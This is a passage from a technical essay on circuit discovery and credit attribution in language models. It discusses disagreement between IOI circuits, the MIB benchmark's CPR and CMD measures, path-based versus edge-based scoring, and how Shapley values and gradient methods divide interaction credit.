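Reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions, which is more worrying. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using many combinations of search objective, replacement values, prompts and other settings. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent in late layers.

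The 4 percent overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a small circuit overlaps very little with a large one even if the large one contains it. With size held fixed, pairs of circuits disagreed about the main layers 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but the circuits still disagreed too often for any one of them to be a reliable guide to where the behaviour is.

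Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using common and rare words. The circuits differed in their edges, even between repeated searches on words of similar frequency, but edges found with one group of words generally helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. By contrast, Mahale found almost no correlation between what different circuits did. This conflict more likely comes from the search method, which Bayat Makou and colleagues kept fixed and Mahale varied, than from the studies' different tasks and models. Some of Mahale's circuits had to explain different things because their replacement values differed.

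Other results suggest that a core of edges matters more than the rest. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent whether something is alive. In every model, patching just the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the score for matching normal behaviour to below 0.1. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds that the rest of a model performs badly without the circuit. These tests show that the selected edges are important, but two different circuits could still share a few essential edges.

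The model may also not use a single circuit for a whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard searches average their scores over all of a task's examples, which hides any differences in how the model handles them.

### What the architecture fixes

The best argument for a privileged graph is that dividing the network into heads and neurons isn't arbitrary. Each head has its own softmax, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. If we replaced a layer's neurons with mixtures of them and applied the same function to each mixture, the network would usually compute something else. We can also switch off one head or neuron directly, which we can't do to an imaginary connection carrying −2a.

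The architecture doesn't determine how to divide the linear parts of the network. We can split a head's output into any pieces that sum to it. Apart from details of normalisation, we can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing the network's output, as long as we adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, so no particular set of directions is built in. If a head writes both a name and its position, the architecture doesn't determine whether this is one signal or two.

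Layers, heads, queries and neurons are all real parts of a transformer, and the Shapley value can give different answers for each, so we have to choose the unit based on the question. The head is the natural unit for predicting what happens when we remove a head, but we need edges to find out which later component uses its output. Paths are worth the extra work when we suspect that signals cancel, or that one component passes different information to different places.

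If two graphs both fit the architecture but give a component very different shares of the credit, we should not report either share as a fact about the component alone. In the example with three heads, redrawing the other two heads changes g's share, but in both drawings the output disappears when g is removed.

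## Whether the scores predict interventions

We can't observe a fair division of credit, so we can test the scores against what a network does when we remove or replace some of its parts. If a score measures how much a head, edge or path matters, it should help us predict the effects of these interventions.

### A benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) appeared in 2025 to compare methods of finding circuits on the same models and tasks. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the procedure:

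1. A method gives every edge or component a score, using training prompts.
2. For each of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's edges, the benchmark keeps the edges with the best scores and patches all the others with their values on a reference prompt.
3. It measures how well each circuit C does on new prompts, using the logit difference m:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Two measures then summarise f over all circuit sizes k:

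- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f dk, where higher is better
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f| dk, where 0 is best.

The benchmark uses scores only to rank edges. Suppose we rank the four paths of the small network d = a + b − ab by their Shapley values of 1, 1, −1/2 and −1/2, then restore them one at a time. The direct paths come first, so the output is 1, then 2, 2 and finally 1. Averaging over the four circuit sizes gives a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. If we assign the whole −1 to a → c → d, or to neither path through c, the direct paths still come first and both measures stay the same. A ranking test therefore can't distinguish these ways of dividing the credit.

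The CPR exceeds 1 here because the network without c produces more than the full network does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot. They also object that both measures give circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the components no more weight than circuits with 50 to 51 percent, although the aim is to find small circuits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly find components that work against the answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

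### Edges against paths

The table compares methods on the IOI task. Edge patching measures each edge's effect exactly. Edge attribution estimates the effect from gradients, either at one point or averaged between the reference and the actual input. Isolating Path Effects (IPE), from Brunello and colleagues, follows a change along one path at a time.

| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
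|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution, one gradient | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, averaged gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| IPE with a reference prompt | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2 small, IPE was close to the best method, but on Qwen-2.5 it was only slightly better than random scores. It also did poorly on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, with a CPR of 0.45 and a CMD of 0.54. (Arad and colleagues list the 0.54 under arithmetic, apparently by mistake.) When Brunello and colleagues deleted paths instead of substituting reference values, the results on GPT-2 small worsened to a CPR of 0.72 and a CMD of 0.28.

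A CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 can't come from the same circuits, because if f averages 2.24, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.24. The CPR was probably measured on circuits that keep the edges with the highest signed scores, and the CMD on circuits that keep those with the largest absolute scores. A method can therefore do well on both measures without finding any single circuit that does well on both.

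The results for Qwen-2.5 don't show that paths are worse units than edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges for a model with so many layers, since it kept returning to the same edges on different paths. Exact edge patching also did much worse by CMD on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2 small, while averaged gradients did well on both, so measuring each effect exactly evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

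The benchmark accepts scores for edges but not for paths, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths they had found through it. This would be harmless for path contributions, which add up by definition, but patching effects don't. In the small network, each path through c has a patching effect of −1, so the edge from c to d would get −2, although patching that edge has an effect of only −1. In a language model, an edge can also get a large score just because the search found many paths through it. Keeping an edge also keeps every path that uses it, including paths the search rejected. A poor result could therefore come from the path scores, the search or the conversion to edge scores, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these causes. A fairer test would keep and patch whole paths.

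Brunello and colleagues also compared their results with the published IOI circuit. Their method recovered 97.5 percent of its nodes but only 47.6 percent of its edges, which they attribute to the much larger number of possible edges. Neither figure accounts for wrongly included components, so a method that returned the whole model would score 100 percent on both.

### Later results

A hybrid ensemble that averages the scores of four edge methods had the best CPR for IOI in the 2025 shared task, with 2.43 on GPT-2 small and 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that it also had the best overall performance on the leaderboard. Another strong entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a replacement for averaged gradients, on the benchmark.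 RelP holds some nonlinear parts of the model constant and can score either components or edges.

None of these methods scores whole paths. The ensemble's success also shows that a good ranking is little evidence that the scores are fair shares. The ensemble's score is useful for choosing edges, but it averages numbers with different meanings, so it has no natural interpretation as a share of the output.

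MIB tests whether a circuit can do the task when everything else is patched. *Slaying the Hydra* adds the reverse test, which it calls "kill": the damage from patching the circuit, divided by the damage from patching every candidate component. The two tests can favour different heads because of backups. In the IOI circuit, noising the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When the researchers prevented some later components from responding, the drops were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

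Their method, JuntaLearner, therefore scores sets of heads instead of single heads. It starts with large sets, shrinks them during training, and learns which heads belong in sets that do a lot of damage when patched. Across five tasks and three models, it beat gradient-based methods on the kill test and did at least as well as exact single-head patching. Training on shrinking sets also gave better scores than training on single heads in every model, which is good evidence that interactions between heads help predict the effects of removal.

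JuntaLearner accounts for interactions but doesn't divide the credit for them fairly. It ranks heads by gradients that it rescales and clips during training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the rescaling and clipping as engineering choices that don't follow from their definition of a causal effect.

### Credit that remains when the task is gone

UNPACK assigns credit from a single run without patching anything, so it is less obvious that its scores should predict the effects of interventions. Chen and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they calculated its influence on the scores inside later attention heads or MLP blocks. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to all later blocks of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

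Within a layer, the rank correlation between influence and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks, depending on the model. These correlations are strong, but the researchers chose five components per layer with scores spread across the observed range, and such components are easier to rank than ones with similar scores. The correlations also don't test how UNPACK divides credit.

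A second test checked whether UNPACK finds the connections that path patching found in the IOI circuit. The table shows the median rank, over 100 prompts, of the expected heads among all heads that feed the receiving heads through the named branch.

| Expected connection | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → queries of name movers | 1 | 3 |
| Induction heads → values of S-inhibition heads | 2 | 5 |
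| Previous token heads → keys of induction heads | 3 | 7 |

UNPACK also ranked duplicate token heads first among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values. On the greater-than task, the highest-ranked member of each expected group placed between 2 and 3.5 when layer-0 components were excluded and between 4 and 10 when they were included. Layer-0 components therefore get a lot of credit on both tasks, often more than the components that path patching identified.

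To find out why, Chen and colleagues ran control prompts with three different names, so no name repeated and there was no indirect object to identify. Most of the expected components appeared much less often among the inputs to the receiving heads. Their frequency fell by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6 but hardly changed in layer 0. For example, head 3.0, a duplicate token head, accounted for 4.4 percent of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts but only 0.2 percent on the controls. Head 0.1's share rose from 10.8 to 14.7 percent.

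Chen and colleagues compare layer-0 components to a bias term, which adds to the output whatever the input. If a head writes the same vector on the actual and the reference prompt, it can contribute a lot to the logit, but patching its output from one prompt to the other has no effect. Setting that output to zero might still do great damage. Contribution and causal effect are therefore not interchangeable, because the first describes what took part in the computation and the second describes what changes under a particular replacement.

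Comparing credit on the task and control prompts helps separate them, but it requires a reference input, which the algebraic expansion seemed to avoid. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for the greater-than task, so they couldn't make the same diagnosis there.

Steady credit doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant to the task, either. Head 0.1 is one of the three duplicate token heads in the published IOI circuit. A head can get the same credit on two prompts while writing different information, and patching it would then change the output.

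In UNPACK's last test, Chen and colleagues removed input tokens in order of their credit, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and compared how fast the probability of the model's prediction fell. The area between the two curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, and about zero for a random order. Information Flow Routes never gives negative credit and ignores which token the model is predicting, so two very different ways of assigning credit can rank tokens about equally well.

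### One path and thousands of paths

The test is stricter for path contributions. They are supposed to sum to the change in the output, so they should predict both a ranking and the size of that change. Liu and colleagues checked this on the silent neuron in their digit-recognition network, using the 100 strongest paths from that neuron to the logit for 3.

They patched each path in 3,001 contexts. In 3,000 of these, they also set each of the other 127 neurons in the first hidden layer to its baseline value with a probability of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. In the remaining one, they left the other neurons alone. The path contributions followed the patching effects closely, and usually differed from them by much less than the effects varied between contexts.

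This makes path contribution a reasonable summary of these effects but doesn't show that it's the best one, because any number near the middle of a wide range would pass the same test. No context patched only some of the silent neuron's other paths, so the contexts provide little evidence about interactions among those paths.

Liu and colleagues then patched many paths at once. For each combination of ten digits and ten logits, they patched all the neuron's positive paths, all its negative paths, or all 16,384 paths, and plotted the effect against the sum of the patched paths' contributions. The points lay close to the diagonal, so the sums predicted the size of the effects. This is better evidence than a correlation, which would be just as high if every prediction were doubled.

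Even this result doesn't settle how to divide an interaction, as the small network shows. Patching both direct paths has an effect of 2, patching both paths through c has an effect of −1, and patching all four has an effect of 1. The sums of the path contributions match all three effects, but they would also match if we gave the paths through c −0.9 and −0.1, because the test always patches those two together. The test can reject shares of −1 each, which sum to −2, but to learn anything about how the −1 is split, we have to patch one path without the other.

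The network was also a small MNIST classifier, and the test covered a single neuron. Removing one of 128 neurons may be a small enough change for the rest of the network to respond almost linearly, and all the rules agree on a linear network. The same match may not hold for a group of important heads in a language model.

### Adding up attention heads

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, from October 2026, comes closer to that case. The researchers gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They used direct logit attribution to calculate how much of this change came from each head at the last position.

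For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they sampled 500 sets of heads and added up their attributions. They then intervened on each whole set by setting the heads' outputs to zero or replacing them with averages from prompts with the other number of Bs. The correlation between the summed attributions and the measured effect ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 for setting outputs to zero and from 0.76 to 0.88 for replacement.

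Adding the scores therefore predicts much of the effect of intervening on a set of heads, even though it ignores interactions. But it leaves 15 to 43 percent of the variation unexplained, and the paper warns that a correlation puts no limit on the size of the errors. The setting also favours direct attribution, because the interventions changed only the last position, where heads can write straight to the output. They therefore left out most of what earlier heads do by passing information between positions.

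The paper also compares two ways of choosing heads. One ranks them by attribution alone, while the other tests candidates together with the heads already chosen. With eight heads, the second method improved a combined measure of removal and recovery by only 0.006 to 0.039, where a perfect score is 1. For this purpose, attribution was nearly as good as a search that needs much more computation. Interactions between heads still mattered in some cases, since adding a head within small pools of candidates lowered the combined measure 17 to 31 percent of the time.

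### An experiment to separate the rules

To compare two rules, we need a case where they disagree. The Shapley value and accumulated gradients disagree on the neuron max(2a − b, 0) at a = b = 1, with a reference of zero. We can use each input's share to predict the effect of removing that input, and a tenth of the share to predict the effect of reducing the input by 10 percent.

| Intervention | Actual effect | Shapley prediction | Gradient prediction |
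|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a, averaged over b present and absent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Remove b, averaged over a present and absent | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reduce a by 10 percent | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Reduce b by 10 percent | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

Each rule exactly predicts the effects of the kind of change it averages over, which is removals for the Shapley value and small reductions for accumulated gradients.

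The best split of the −1 in the small network also depends on how many paths we plan to remove. Suppose each path keeps its actual input with probability p, independently of the others. We want to predict the output by adding a constant to the fixed scores of the paths still in place. The scores that minimise the squared error are 1 for each direct path and −p for each path through c. If we rarely remove anything, the best score for a path through c is close to −1, the effect of removing one path from the full network. If we remove almost everything, it is close to 0, the effect of keeping one path alone. The Shapley value of −1/2 is best when p is 1/2.

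A useful experiment on a language model would therefore first fix the units, the reference prompts and how often each component will be removed. It would concentrate on heads with large interactions and include many sets that separate a head from its partners, such as a name mover without its backups. The researchers would use each rule to predict the change in the logit difference on new prompts, then compare the rules by their errors in logits instead of by rank correlations. They should also include a simple baseline, such as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

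Such an experiment could show which rule is most useful for the chosen intervention, but not which division is fair. Two researchers could agree on the small network's output in all 16 contexts, leaving no further patching experiments to run, and still disagree about how to divide the −1.
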